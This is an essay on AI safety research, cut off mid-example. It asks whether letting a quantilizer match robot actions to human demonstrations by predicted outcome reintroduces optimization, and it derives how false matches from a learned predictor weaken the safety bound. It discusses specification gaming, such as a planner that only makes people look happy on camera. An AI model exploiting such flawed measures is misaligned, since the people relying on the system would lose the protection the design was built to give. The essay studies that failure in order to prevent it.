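# Does matching AI actions to human actions by their predicted outcomes bring optimization back into a quantilizer?

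## Quantilizers, human demonstrations and matching by outcome

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that chooses at random among the better actions in some trusted distribution, whereas a conventional agent looks for the single best action. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed the design in 2015 to address a problem with specifying goals. People who give a machine a goal must express it as a utility function, a rule that scores each action, and the rule nearly always leaves out something they care about. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a machine whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose utility function doesn't account for market crashes. If the most profitable trading plan would crash the market, a machine that maximizes its score will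 follow that plan.

This problem is known as Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks a goal in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it once someone makes choices to score well on it. Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) gives the example of a paperclip factory. Output is normally correlated with the factory's value to its owner, but a factory with extremely high output is probably doing something the owner would hate. A maximizer chooses whatever scores highest, so it selects the extreme cases in which the measure is unreliable.

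### The definition and the bound

A quantilizer needs a set of actions, a utility function to rank them, a base distribution D that assigns probability D(a) to each action a, and a number q between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the actions from best to worst and takes actions from the top until their combined probability reaches q. It then draws one of these actions at random, in proportion to D. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) describes the two extremes. At q = 1, the agent samples from D, which is imitation. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under D.

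Suppose D gives each of 100 actions a probability of 1%, and let q = 0.1. The quantilizer picks one of the ten actions with the highest utility, each with probability 10%. Now suppose that one of the hundred actions does 100 units of damage that the utility function does not count, and that the rest do none. Sampling from D causes 1 unit of damage on average. The quantilizer causes 10 units on average if the harmful action is among the top ten, and none otherwise. A maximizer causes the full 100 units whenever the harmful action ranks first. That can easily happen, because the action may rank first precisely because the utility function ignores the damage.

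When the probabilities are uneven, q is a fraction of the total probability, not of the number of actions. If the best action has a base probability of 6% and the second best 7%, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the first with probability 60% and the second with probability 40%, because only 4 of the second action's 7 percentage points fit within the top 10%. If all 7 had fit, its probability would have been 70%.

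The safety property of the design is a bound on hidden cost. Write c(a) for the hidden cost of an action, and suppose that c is never negative. Then the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof takes two lines, with Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer gives to action a:

1. For every action, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of actions inside the slice by 1/q, multiplies that of the action on the boundary by 1/q or less, and sets the rest to zero.
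2. Multiply both sides by c(a), which is never negative, and add up over all actions: Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

So the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from its base distribution, and the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

All the protection comes from the cap on how much more likely any one action can become. The proof doesn't depend on what the hidden cost is, so nobody has to foresee the market crash. It doesn't depend on the utility function either, so the bound would hold even if the ranking were nonsense, although the agent would then be useless.

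The bound depends on costs never being negative. Suppose that one of the hundred actions does 100 units of hidden damage and another does 100 units of hidden good, so the base distribution has an average hidden cost of zero. If a 0.1-quantilizer has the harmful action in its top ten and the beneficial one outside it, its average hidden cost is 10 units. The bound fails because it allows only ten times the base average, which is zero. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, sampling from D unchanged is the only strategy that keeps any guarantee. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly where common actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games, where the agent makes many choices in a row.

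If no action's probability may exceed D(a)/q, a quantilizer is the best strategy available, because it gets the most utility by filling the top-ranked actions up to that cap. Carey states in the same theorem that a strategy has no guarantee if it gives any probability to an action with D(a) = 0. Such an action never occurs in the base distribution, so it could do unlimited harm without changing that distribution's average harm.

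Taylor's 2016 piece also interprets the bound in terms of Goodhart's law. Even if the utility function overestimates true value only slightly on average over the base distribution, it can overrate an action with a base probability of one in a thousand by 1,000 units, because this adds only 1 unit to the average error. A maximizer may choose that action with certainty and lose all 1,000 units. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses it at most one time in a hundred, so its expected loss is at most 10 units.

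### Human behaviour as the base distribution

This bound is a multiple of the average harm done by actions drawn from the base distribution, so it is useful only if that harm is small. The designer therefore needs a distribution of actions that do little harm on average, including kinds of harm that nobody has thought to specify. Human behaviour is the natural candidate. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, which makes the agent a compromise between a person and a maximizer. The agent mostly keeps to actions a person might take, and uses the utility function to favour the better ones.

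Carey explains why we might expect actions typical of human demonstrations to be safe. A teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions, but will normally respect it while demonstrating the task. For example, someone who shows a robot how to clear a table probably won't tell it not to break the glasses, but will usually avoid breaking them, so a distribution of such demonstrations contains very few actions that break glasses.

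Researchers still disagree about how far imitation can be trusted as a safe reference. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. The arguments date from 2008 to 2023, and their proponents include the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger.

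If one human action in 10,000 causes a serious accident, the bound for q = 0.01 allows one accident in 100 actions. The actual rate may be lower, since the accidents may fall outside the quantilizer's top slice, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. With a small q, the bound is therefore useful only if serious accidents are very rare in the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on how the designer specifies that distribution. The reference entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appeared, presents the design as more of a theoretical tool than something one could build.

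### Why a machine may be unable to copy a person

So far the human and the machine have chosen from the same list of actions, but often they can't. A robot arm with a different number of joints, different proportions and weaker motors can't exactly copy the movements of a human arm. When the bodies of learner and demonstrator differ, we need some way to say which states and actions of one correspond to those of the other. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues, 2020) notes that many methods avoid this problem by having the human demonstrate on the robot, by guiding its arm by hand or steering it remotely.

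Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, shows in *Against mimicry* how badly things can go when a machine tries to copy a person whom it cannot match. He starts with a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. In his view, its great merit is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes in a way that anyone can understand. He also thinks that several obvious objections have answers. If it is unclear what it would mean for a person to be in the AI's situation, we can imagine the person operating the AI by remote control. If the person is not very good at the task, they can work with help from another AI, and the copycat can imitate the pair. If predicting a person seems a roundabout way to solve a problem, the predictor can use a planning algorithm internally to work out what plan the person would follow.

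He thinks the objection about mismatched abilities is harder to answer, and he illustrates it with a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human demonstrator. In 95% of trials, the human stacks the blocks successfully in about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It is just as capable of failing as the human, and its collapses look nearly the same.

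We would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the human never does, and Christiano points out that by many natural definitions the best imitation is for the robot to fail every time. He names three such definitions, which are easy to quantify. Let p be the share of trials in which the robot knocks the pile over.

- *The chance that robot and human do the same thing.* Failing is the only behaviour they share, so this chance is 0.05 × p. It is highest when p = 1, and even then it is only 5%.
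- *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Measured from the robot's behaviour to the human's, it is infinite as soon as the robot ever does something that the human never does. Slow stacking is such a thing. The only finite value comes at p = 1, where the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.
- *The difficulty of telling the two apart.* A judge who watches one trial, with even odds on who is performing, recognizes the robot at once from a slow stack. Against a robot that always fails, the judge still guesses correctly 97.5% of the time, because the human so rarely fails. The result here is a little weaker than for the other two measures, since any robot that fails in at least 5% of trials does equally well against a judge who only guesses. If the judge also states a degree of confidence and a logarithmic rule scores it, failing every time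 is the best disguise outright.

Christiano expects gaps like the block-stacking robot's almost everywhere, and thinks that most realistic systems will be unable to mimic human performance exactly in any rich domain. Even a machine that is superhuman in many respects may be unable to match people in others. Its behaviour then depends on how it approximates human performance, so there is no longer a simple guarantee that it will do nothing its user wouldn't do. Christiano adds that one would not even want that guarantee, because the right behaviour for the robot is one that the human never shows.

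The same difficulty affects a quantilizer. Let D be the distribution of the human's movements, and let the utility function rank a finished stack above a collapsed pile. A 0.1-quantilizer then samples from the 3-second stacks, none of which the robot can carry out. If the designer first removes from D everything the robot cannot do, only the collapses remain, so the quantilizer is certain to pick one. If the designer adds slow stacking to the list of actions, its probability is D(a) = 0, and Carey's theorem gives no protection for such actions.

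Christiano's own response is to fall back on maximization as a way to imitate people. The machine could maximize at the level of actions, for instance by seeking the highest score from a rater who judges how well its movements reproduce the intended behaviour. It could also maximize at the level of outcomes, as in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from their behaviour and then pursues it. Christiano considers this response sensible, and the only one that researchers really understood when he was writing. But he also wants to avoid some of the problems with maximization, as do people who turn to quantilizers to get away from maximizing, so he thinks it is worth some effort to repair direct imitation.

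### Counting an action as humanlike by its result

A less drastic fix, matching by outcome, keeps the human reference but counts a machine action as humanlike if a human could have produced the same result, however different the movements. The robot's slow stacking qualifies because it ends in a tower of blocks, just as the human's fast stacking does.

Roboticists had worked on this idea well before anyone proposed quantilizers. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues describe JABBERWOCKY, a system they built to turn a human demonstration into commands for quite different machines. In one example, a person moves three coloured blocks around a square surface 50 centimetres on a side, and motion sensors record where each block goes and how it rotates. The system ignores the person's arm movements and posture. On one of the two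 simulated robot platforms, three mobile robots stand in for the blocks. They have no human arm movement to copy, but they can still end up arranged as the blocks were.

The same work shows that "the same result" can mean several things. Suppose the person slides a block from the 10-centimetre mark to the 30-centimetre mark, and the robot's block starts at 25. The robot could move its block the same distance, to 45, or to the same place, 30. It could also aim for the same arrangement relative to the other blocks. When the starting positions differ, no single move satisfies all of these, and Alissandrakis and colleagues find that the choice among them changes the character of the imitation. In their system, the designers make that choice in advance.

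*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests robots that watch a video of a human task and then have to reproduce it in their own scene. It distinguishes four levels by how much the two scenes differ. At the first level, the scenes are identical and the robot should repeat the motion. At the second, the same objects are in different places, so the robot has to bring them to the same final state by a different path. This level is matching by outcome, in the sense of equal final states. At the third, the objects themselves differ, with loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag, and only the task of making tea carries over. At the fourth, there is no tea, and the robot has to serve the same purpose with matcha powder. Across nine current models, performance held steady over the first three levels and collapsed at the fourth, although every model succeeded on less than 13% of the tasks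 that were new to it. These figures measure whether a robot can achieve the match, not whether the matched action is safe.

Roughly, a quantilizer that matched by outcome would use a base distribution over results, which in the block example is 95% towers and 5% collapsed piles. The agent ranks those results by utility, keeps the top tenth, and looks for an action of its own that leads to one of them. The top tenth are all towers, so the robot stacks the blocks every time, though slowly. If all the hidden cost lies in the result, a robot's tower has the same hidden cost as a human's, and the 1/q bound carries over from the human's results to the robot's. That is a strong assumption, because a description that records only the final position of the blocks leaves out anything the robot's arm knocked over in the 7 extra seconds.

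A robot can compare the table with the recording after it has finished, but a quantilizer also has to judge the match before it acts. It cannot try out each candidate action to see whether a human would have produced the result, because the bound is there to limit harm. For blocks on a flat surface, JABBERWOCKY can use simple geometry to calculate where to move each block. For most interesting tasks, no one has the formulas to do this, so the machine needs an outcome predictor, a learned model (many researchers say "world model") that takes a situation and a possible action and predicts what will follow.

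Matching by outcome changes the evidence that an action is safe. When a machine copies people directly, they have already performed the action, and their behaviour did little harm on average. When it matches by outcome, people have produced the result, but only the predictor connects the machine's action to it. If the predictor is wrong, the machine may take an action that is predicted to have an ordinary human result but actually has one that no human would have brought about. The human record contains no information about how much harm such a false match does.

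The AI searches through many candidate actions and keeps those whose predicted outcomes look human and score well. Every learned predictor makes some mistakes, and a few false matches scattered at random might do little harm. Does selecting actions by their predicted outcomes favor false matches, as Goodhart's law suggests, and does it favor them enough to remove the guarantee that was the reason for building a quantilizer?

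## How predicted outcomes are used to match actions

Suppose a household has recordings of a person clearing the dinner table on a thousand evenings and wants a robot arm to take over. The person stacks plates along one forearm and carries two glasses in one hand. The robot has a two-finger gripper and must carry things one at a time, so it can't copy the person's movements. But nearly all the recordings end with the plates in the rack, the glasses beside them and nothing broken, and the robot may be able to reach that same outcome with different movements.

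The arm's software uses three quantities to choose a movement. H(o) is the share of the person's evenings that ended in outcome o. The proposal distribution π(a) is the probability that the software proposes machine action a before any comparison with the human record. The outcome predictor supplies P̂(o|a), the estimated probability that a leads to o. The hat distinguishes this estimate from the real probability, which may differ.

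The software can discard proposed actions whose predicted outcome isn't a human one, sample actions according to how likely they are to produce a human outcome, or search for the action whose predicted outcome is closest to a human one. These procedures differ mainly in how strongly they select for human outcomes.

### Filtering proposals

Filtering is the simplest of them:

1. Draw a machine action from π, such as some sequence of reaches, grips and releases.
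2. Run the predictor on it.
3. Keep the action if the predicted outcome appears in the person's record, or is close enough to one that does. Otherwise discard it.
4. Carry out one of the surviving actions at random, or rank the survivors by utility and apply a quantilizer to them.

If a fraction p of the proposals survives, each survivor becomes 1/p times as likely as it was under π. Keeping a fraction p applies log₂(1/p) bits of selection, so keeping half applies one bit, keeping 1 in 1,024 applies ten, and a 0.1-quantilizer applies about 3.3. When one selection follows another, the fractions multiply and the bits add, so a ten-bit filter followed by a 0.1-quantilizer applies about 13.3 bits.

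Filtering can't apply more than log₂(1/p) bits, however long it runs. Every proposal that passes comes from the same distribution, so collecting more of them changes nothing as long as the software picks among them at random. A designer can set q directly but has much less control over p, which depends on how good the proposals are and how strict the match is. If the arm's proposals are random movements, perhaps one in a billion clears the table, and the filter applies about 30 bits. If they come from a controller that already handles crockery well, one in ten may pass. Requiring each glass to end up within a centimetre of where the person would put it lowers p further.

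Bits can also be used to compare quantilizers with ordinary optimizers. Suppose an optimizer has a fixed list of 2ⁿ actions, drawn at random from the base distribution, and can output only the position of its choice on the list, which takes n bits. The list probably contains an action from the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, so this optimizer does about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. Making the list a few times longer makes such an action almost certain and adds only a bit or two. Conversely, if actions are programs and shorter programs are more probable, the best program of at most n bits has a probability not far below 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q no larger than that probability must choose something at least as good.

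Doubting that restricting an AI's output can make it safe doesn't seem like enough reason to dismiss quantilizers. The optimizer with the random list makes no action more than 2ⁿ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The same cap protects the quantilizer, and the protection comes from keeping n small. We therefore need to know how many bits of optimization a matching procedure applies, and to which distribution. A filter applies them to machine proposals, and the human recordings don't measure the average harm of those proposals.

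### Sampling actions backwards from a human outcome

Conditional sampling starts from the human record:

1. Draw an outcome o from H, such as plates in the rack with the glasses to their left.
2. Give each machine action the weight π(a) × P̂(o|a), which is high if the software often considers the action and the predictor expects it to lead to o.
3. Draw an action in proportion to these weights.

This is Bayes' rule, P̂(a|o) = π(a)P̂(o|a)/P̂(o), where P̂(o) is the predicted probability that a random proposal leads to o. If the predictor assigns one certain outcome to each action, the procedure is the same as a filter that admits only actions predicted to lead to o. If it gives probabilities, actions that might not lead to o can still be drawn, but with less weight.

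The selection is again limited, because P̂(o|a) can't exceed 1, so no action becomes more than 1/P̂(o) times as likely as it was under π. Averaged over the human outcomes the software might draw, an action's probability grows by a factor of Σ H(o)P̂(o|a)/P̂(o). This is a weighted average of the ratios H(o)/P̂(o), so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the arm's proposals already led to the person's outcomes in the person's proportions, every ratio would be 1 and the procedure would return π. The selection is strong where people often bring about outcomes that the machine's proposals rarely would. For example, if 99% of the person's evenings end with a tidy rack but only one in a thousand of the arm's proposals would lead to one, the factor can reach 990, or just under ten bits.

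An engineer can also skip the explicit calculation and train an inverse model, which infers the action directly from the situations before and after it. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) treats controllers, outcome predictors and inverse models as different ways of querying one joint distribution over future observations and actions. On this view, an inverse model applies Bayes' rule with the actions in its training data as the proposal distribution. If the people who recorded the arm's movements never swept plates off the table, the model should give sweeping very little weight. We can rely on this only to the extent that the training data covers the situations in which the model is later used.

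The method in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) comes close to the table example. It turns video of a person into synthetic video of a robot doing the same task, then uses an inverse model to label the synthetic video with robot actions. The inverse model, trained on recordings of people controlling the robot remotely, takes two frames some steps apart and predicts the joint movements between them. For seven of the eleven real-world tasks in the benchmark, human video was the only demonstration. The inverse model estimates wrist positions less accurately than a direct reconstruction of the human hand does. The method therefore corrects the wrist but keeps the predicted finger joints, so it matches partly by result and partly by movement.

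*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) describes a purer form of matching by outcome. The user specifies how an object should move, a video model generates a video of a robot moving it that way, and an inverse model extracts the robot's commands from the video. In the table example, the user would specify only the plate's path to the rack. *Human-as-Humanoid* (2026) instead copies a person's movements directly to a robot with a similar enough body, without using predicted outcomes. It reconstructs the person's upper-body pose and hand motion from video and solves for the 60 joint values that put the humanoid robot in a corresponding pose.

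Inverse models also vary in whether they sample. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a model of how small robot actions move each pixel in the camera image, then inverts it to recover the action behind a predicted pixel motion. The inversion returns the single best-fitting action, with a penalty on large actions, so it is closer to search than to sampling. *EVO-WAM* (2026) trains its inverse model on recordings of both successful and failed attempts, because a failed attempt still shows which action caused which motion. For example, if the arm drops a glass while clearing a table, the recording still shows what opening the gripper does.

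The approach is also used in a consumer product. NEO, a home robot from 1X, derives its actions from video that a model generates from a text prompt. An inverse model then translates the video into movements, according to a company press release carried by AAP. Humanoid.guide's *1x world model* reports that 1X acknowledges the generated videos can look plausible while violating constraints of depth, contact and geometry. Hou and colleagues identify the same weakness in the whole family of methods, noting that errors accumulate when a convincing video shows something the robot can't do. If the video shows a glass passing through the side of the rack, the inverse model still returns some action, and the robot hits the rack with the real glass.

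1X has also tried generating several futures and picking the best, and has suggested that a model could eventually do the picking. Choosing the best of eight futures adds at most three bits of optimization, regardless of what the inverse model does afterwards. If a model did the choosing, that optimization would favor the futures it rates highest, including any it overrates by mistake.

### Searching for the closest match

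Search takes a human outcome as its target and looks for the action whose predicted outcome is closest to it. For the table, the target could be a photograph taken after the person had finished. The robot controller V-JEPA 2-AC, which *V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduces, plans toward a goal image as follows:

1. Convert the current camera image and the goal image into grids of numerical features.
2. Draw 800 candidate actions from a bell curve centred on no movement.
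3. Predict the features that would follow each action, and add up their absolute differences from the goal's features.
4. Move the centre and width of the bell curve to fit the candidates that came closest, and draw again. Do this for ten rounds.
5. Carry out the action at the centre of the final curve, take a new image and start again.

This is the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for searching large sets of options. If it kept the best tenth of its candidates in each round, ten rounds would apply very roughly 33 bits of optimization. That is as selective as taking the best of ten billion blind draws, but the software evaluates only 8,000 actions. Later rounds add less if the curve has already narrowed around one spot.

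The search has no built-in limit on its selectivity like 1/p or 1/P̂(o). Another round or another thousand candidates makes it more selective, until it runs out of time or finds no better action. The proposal distribution only sets where the search starts, so the search can choose with certainty a movement that was very unlikely under that distribution. Once it has a target, the search no longer uses H. It picks the candidate with the smallest predicted distance, even if the difference from the next candidate is well within the predictor's error.

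In practice, several things restrain this selection. V-JEPA 2-AC limits each action to a movement of about 13 centimetres, because larger movements are unusual in the training data. Planning further ahead is also hard, since the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Wang, Darrell and colleagues (2026) note that such search methods scale poorly with the number of values needed to specify an action, such as one for every joint in a human body. They get around this by training a small policy that turns a few high-level waypoints into joint movements. The search then needs less compute, which also removes some of the practical restraint on selection.

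Search through a learned predictor can work well. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80% of trials in two labs that were absent from its training data, against 15% for Octo, a robot controller trained by imitation. V-JEPA 2-AC had the help of two intermediate goal images. In one plot of its predictions, a movement of about 5 centimetres scored best when the correct movement was 10. An error like that does little harm if the robot can look again and correct it with its next move, but no later move can undo dropping a glass.

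*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to a predictor with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on data from 12 robot platforms. It plans toward a single image of the finished task. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials. Success generally rose with model size, and prediction error on recorded data was a good guide to planning performance. A larger predictor may be enough to make matching safe for many tasks if its errors shrink faster than search finds them.

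But the recorded data contain actions that someone else chose, while a search chooses its own. Zholus and colleagues found that smaller models often beat larger ones on a simulated task that required reaching around an obstacle. A 300-million-parameter model, for example, earned a higher final reward than a billion-parameter one. They attribute this to training the models to predict only two steps ahead and then using them for longer plans. After they trained the models on ten-step predictions, larger models did better again. A predictor's average accuracy is therefore a better guide to how well it will work for planning when it was trained on predictions like those the planner needs.

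Search can also take place during training. A designer can simulate a policy's behaviour inside the predictor, compare the result with what an expert did, and adjust the policy to reduce the difference. *DITTO* (2023), an imitation method built on world models, gives a good reason for such comparisons, which is that testing a policy only on situations from the expert's record doesn't show how it will behave in situations it creates itself. Each adjustment moves the policy toward actions whose predicted outcomes match better, so selection builds up over training, even though the trained policy picks an action in one step and may look like a simple imitator. This selection has no limit unless the designer adds one, for example by penalizing distance from a trusted policy.

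None of these systems is a quantilizer. Zholus and colleagues made their goal images by moving the robot through a preset motion and placing the object by hand, so the targets were not random draws from human behaviour. Engineers already use conditional sampling and search to find machine actions that produce a desired result, but these examples don't establish whether the selected actions keep the low average harm of human ones.

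### Whether conditioning avoids optimizing

No single author seems to have stated the whole objection to matching by outcome, so this version is pieced together from several sources. Christiano's *Against mimicry* includes a fallback of maximizing over outcomes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a planner that always picks the action with the most happy people in its predicted camera images may pick one that only makes people look happy on camera. The combined argument is that a machine that selects actions through a predictor will favour actions the predictor is wrong about, and so lose the quantilizer's protection.

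A defender of matching can answer that the argument applies to search, and that the machine should sample instead. Cohen, whose paper with Hutter defends the safety of imitation, has replied to Christiano along these lines. He thinks of imitation as approximate Bayesian prediction, in which the machine updates its probabilities for how people act and then samples from the resulting prediction. On his account, it will learn any human ability that it is able to learn. He accepts that it may fail if it has too little data or approximates ideal prediction badly, but he thinks that wanting it to solve the task anyway amounts to wanting safe general AI.

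This is a strong reply where human and machine share the same outputs, such as text or commands typed at a computer, but it's weaker for the robot arm. Cohen's measure of success is the KL divergence from the human's behaviour to the imitator's, which becomes infinite if the imitator never does something that the human does. The arm will never carry three plates on a forearm, as a person might, so the divergence is infinite whatever the arm does, and the measure can't rank its options. Bayesian prediction can still be used to predict which outcome the person would have brought about. But the software needs a model of the arm to turn that outcome into a movement, and recordings of people contain almost no evidence about the arm.

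Hubinger and colleagues also want to sample from predictors rather than plan with them. They note that one can condition a predictor only on observations, such as a camera image of a clear table, not directly on the table being clear. If the arm pushes a glass off the far edge, out of the camera's view, the image is the same. They count some kinds of reinforcement learning as conditioning if training penalizes KL divergence from the original model.

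That inclusion shows how close conditioning is to optimizing. Training with such a penalty, if it fully succeeds, gives each action a probability proportional to π(a) × exp(r(a)/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is the logarithm of P̂(o|a), the predicted chance of reaching the human outcome, the probability is proportional to π(a) × P̂(o|a)^(1/β). At β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. At β = 0.1, an action that the predictor rates at 0.99 gains a factor of about 900 over one rated at 0.5, compared with a factor of 2 under Bayes' rule. As β approaches 0, only the top-rated action is left, which is search. Conditioning and maximization are therefore the same procedure at different values of β, and conditioning has the advantage of limiting selection to a known amount.

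In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn directly compares conditioning with quantilizing. He suggests building a quantilizer from a generative model of human behaviour, either by prompting the model to write as a good and capable person would, or by drawing many samples and returning the best. He is mostly negative about the approach. To the extent that quantilizing makes the model more powerful, it also makes it more dangerous, because it favours outputs that are less typical of the people whose behaviour we trust. It also takes about a thousand samples to get ten bits of optimization. He expects a larger model with more training to be more competitive.

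One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems with no generative model when the training data is safe and one doesn't "need to filter very hard to succeed". Another pointed out that if the training data includes rewards, one can condition on a reward in the top 5%. This gives a 0.05-quantilizer, which applies 4.3 bits of optimization, so conditioning and quantilizing can be the same operation. Its safety depends on how hard it filters and on what it filters. The robot arm may well need to filter hard, because few of its proposals may actually produce a human result.

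Let r be the share of proposals that match a human outcome, and let e be the share of the others that the predictor wrongly passes. If it passes all the real matches, the ratio of false matches to real ones among the survivors is e(1 − r)/r. Once r falls below e, most survivors are false. For example, if one proposal in 10,000 is a real match and the predictor wrongly passes one in 1,000 of the others, the ratio is about ten to one. For the same reason, most positive results from a fairly accurate test for a very rare disease are false alarms. The filter raises the probability of real and false matches by the same factor, 1/p, where p is the share of proposals that pass, so it doesn't favor errors. They are common among the survivors because the filter removes nearly everything else.

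Conditional sampling has a further problem, even with a perfect predictor. Suppose throwing a plate at the rack lands it safely 1% of the time and placing it carefully always works, but the proposals contain 500 throws for every careful placement. Given that the plate ended up safely in the rack, the odds are five to one that the arm threw it. Software that samples from those odds will usually throw the plate, and 99% of the throws will miss. Bayes' rule gives the correct odds for how a safe plate got there, but the household needs an action that is likely to work. A search for the highest P̂(o|a) would choose the careful placement, so search can be safer when the predictor is accurate.

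An inaccurate predictor shifts the advantage back toward sampling. If a single false match has a slightly smaller predicted distance than every real match, a thorough search will choose it, even if real matches outnumber it a thousand to one. Conditional sampling would choose it about once in a thousand draws if π and the predictor gave all of these actions similar weight. Sampling therefore protects against rare false matches when real matches are common, but it loses most of that protection when real matches are rarer than false ones.

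## What the quantilizer's safety bound still guarantees

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the average harm of its base distribution, however badly the actions are ranked. A predictor used only to help rank actions therefore can't break this bound, though its mistakes make the agent less useful. Matching by outcome also uses the predictor to help decide which actions are in the base distribution, where its mistakes can raise the average harm and therefore the bound.

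This asymmetry answers the objection that quantilizers depend on predictors anyway, so there is no reason to worry about using one for matching too. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, so it needs to predict what each action will lead to, whether or not it matches anything. Carey points out that Mishra and colleagues arrived at quantilization independently in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned world model, ranking policies by their predicted performance.

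In the earlier example of a hundred human actions, the worst mistake the predictor can make is to rank the harmful action first. With q = 0.1, that raises the average damage from 1 unit to 10. So ranking errors can make the quantilizer less safe, but they can't raise the average damage above the limit the designer accepted by choosing q.

Now suppose the hundred actions are machine actions that the predictor has classified as humanlike, but it has misclassified twenty of them, each of which does 100 units of damage. The base average is at least 20 units, so the bound allows at least 200, which is more than any of the actions can do. The quantilizer can therefore pick a harmful action every time without violating the bound.

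When hidden costs are never negative, Carey calls the base demonstrations "k-adequate" if their average hidden cost is at most k. A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is then at most k/q. We can estimate k for human actions by watching people. The same k applies to machine actions that a predictor has matched to human outcomes only if the matches are right.

A learned model can be a bad base even when the human and the machine can take the same actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that are penalized for departing from a learned model of a trusted policy. In its simplest example, the model closely approximates the trusted policy but gives a tiny probability to an action that the policy never takes. An agent that copies the model exactly will sometimes take that action, so the KL divergence from the agent to the trusted policy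 is infinite.

The same thing can happen to a quantilizer. If a model of human behaviour gives a probability of one in 1,000 to an action that no person would take, a 0.01-quantilizer may take it up to one time in ten. The quantilizers in Carey's experiments had only samples from the base distribution, and he lists a version of this problem among the errors that may compromise the theoretical guarantee. Matching by outcome seems more prone to this problem, because recordings of people contain little evidence about what the machine's own actions do.

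### False matches in a filtered base

No published work seems to extend the quantilizer's bound to matching by outcome, so the derivation and numerical example below are this report's own. They cover the filter, the simplest of the matching procedures.

Suppose the filter accepts a fraction p of all proposals, and a fraction b of all proposals are false matches. Every false match is an accepted proposal, so b can't exceed p. Assume the quantilizer uses the accepted proposals as its base distribution.

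1. The filter multiplies the probability of every accepted action by 1/p, so D(a) = π(a)/p. False matches therefore make up b/p of the base.
2. The quantilizer multiplies no probability by more than 1/q, so false matches make up at most b/(pq) of its choices. If b/(pq) is greater than 1, they can make up all of its choices.
3. Together, the two steps give Q(a) ≤ π(a)/(pq) for every action. Multiplying by the hidden cost c(a) and adding up over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/(pq) times that of the proposal distribution.

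The guarantee in the third line holds however bad the predictor is, but it depends on the average harm of the machine's proposals, which human recordings don't measure. A designer who trusted the proposals could skip the matching and apply a quantilizer to them directly, with a fraction of pq. This would put the same limit on how much more likely any action could become, and the same bound on hidden harm. Matching makes the agent safer than this only to the extent that the predictor is right.

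Let k be the average hidden harm of real matches and C that of false ones. The base's average hidden harm is (1 − b/p)k + (b/p)C, and the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most that average divided by q. With no false matches, this bound reduces to Carey's original k/q. If a false match does a thousand times as much harm as a real one, false matches contribute about half of the base's average harm when they make up only 0.1% of the base.

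Researchers who filter the output of language models are familiar with the share b/p. They generate many candidate answers and keep those that a verifier, such as a set of tests or another model, accepts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), on training models to solve mathematical problems, gives the same formula: the share of accepted solutions that are false is the rate of false passes divided by the rate of all passes. As the formula predicts, human experts who rechecked accepted solutions found more errors on problems that had taken more attempts before a solution passed. Language models that rechecked the solutions underestimated how often the verifier had been wrong.

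*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) both show that generating more candidates doesn't lower this share. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the verifier's precision, which is 1 − b/p in the notation used here.

The analogy covers a filter followed by a random choice, which is a quantilizer with q = 1. A smaller q adds the factor of 1/q from the second line of the derivation, and these three papers don't address that factor.

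Conditional sampling has its own limit in place of 1/p, but search has no such limit. If the software searches for the closest match to each human outcome and puts only those matches in the base, false matches can fill the base even when they are extremely rare among the proposals.

### A numerical example

Suppose the robot arm's software considers 10,000,000 proposed movements, of which 1,000 would leave the table as a person might have left it. The predictor correctly accepts all 1,000 and wrongly accepts one in 100,000 of the others, or about 100 movements. Such a predictor would be extraordinarily good by current standards.

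The filter has raised the share of movements that are real matches from one in 10,000 to ten in eleven. But the base distribution now contains 1,100 movements, of which 100, or 9.1%, are false matches.

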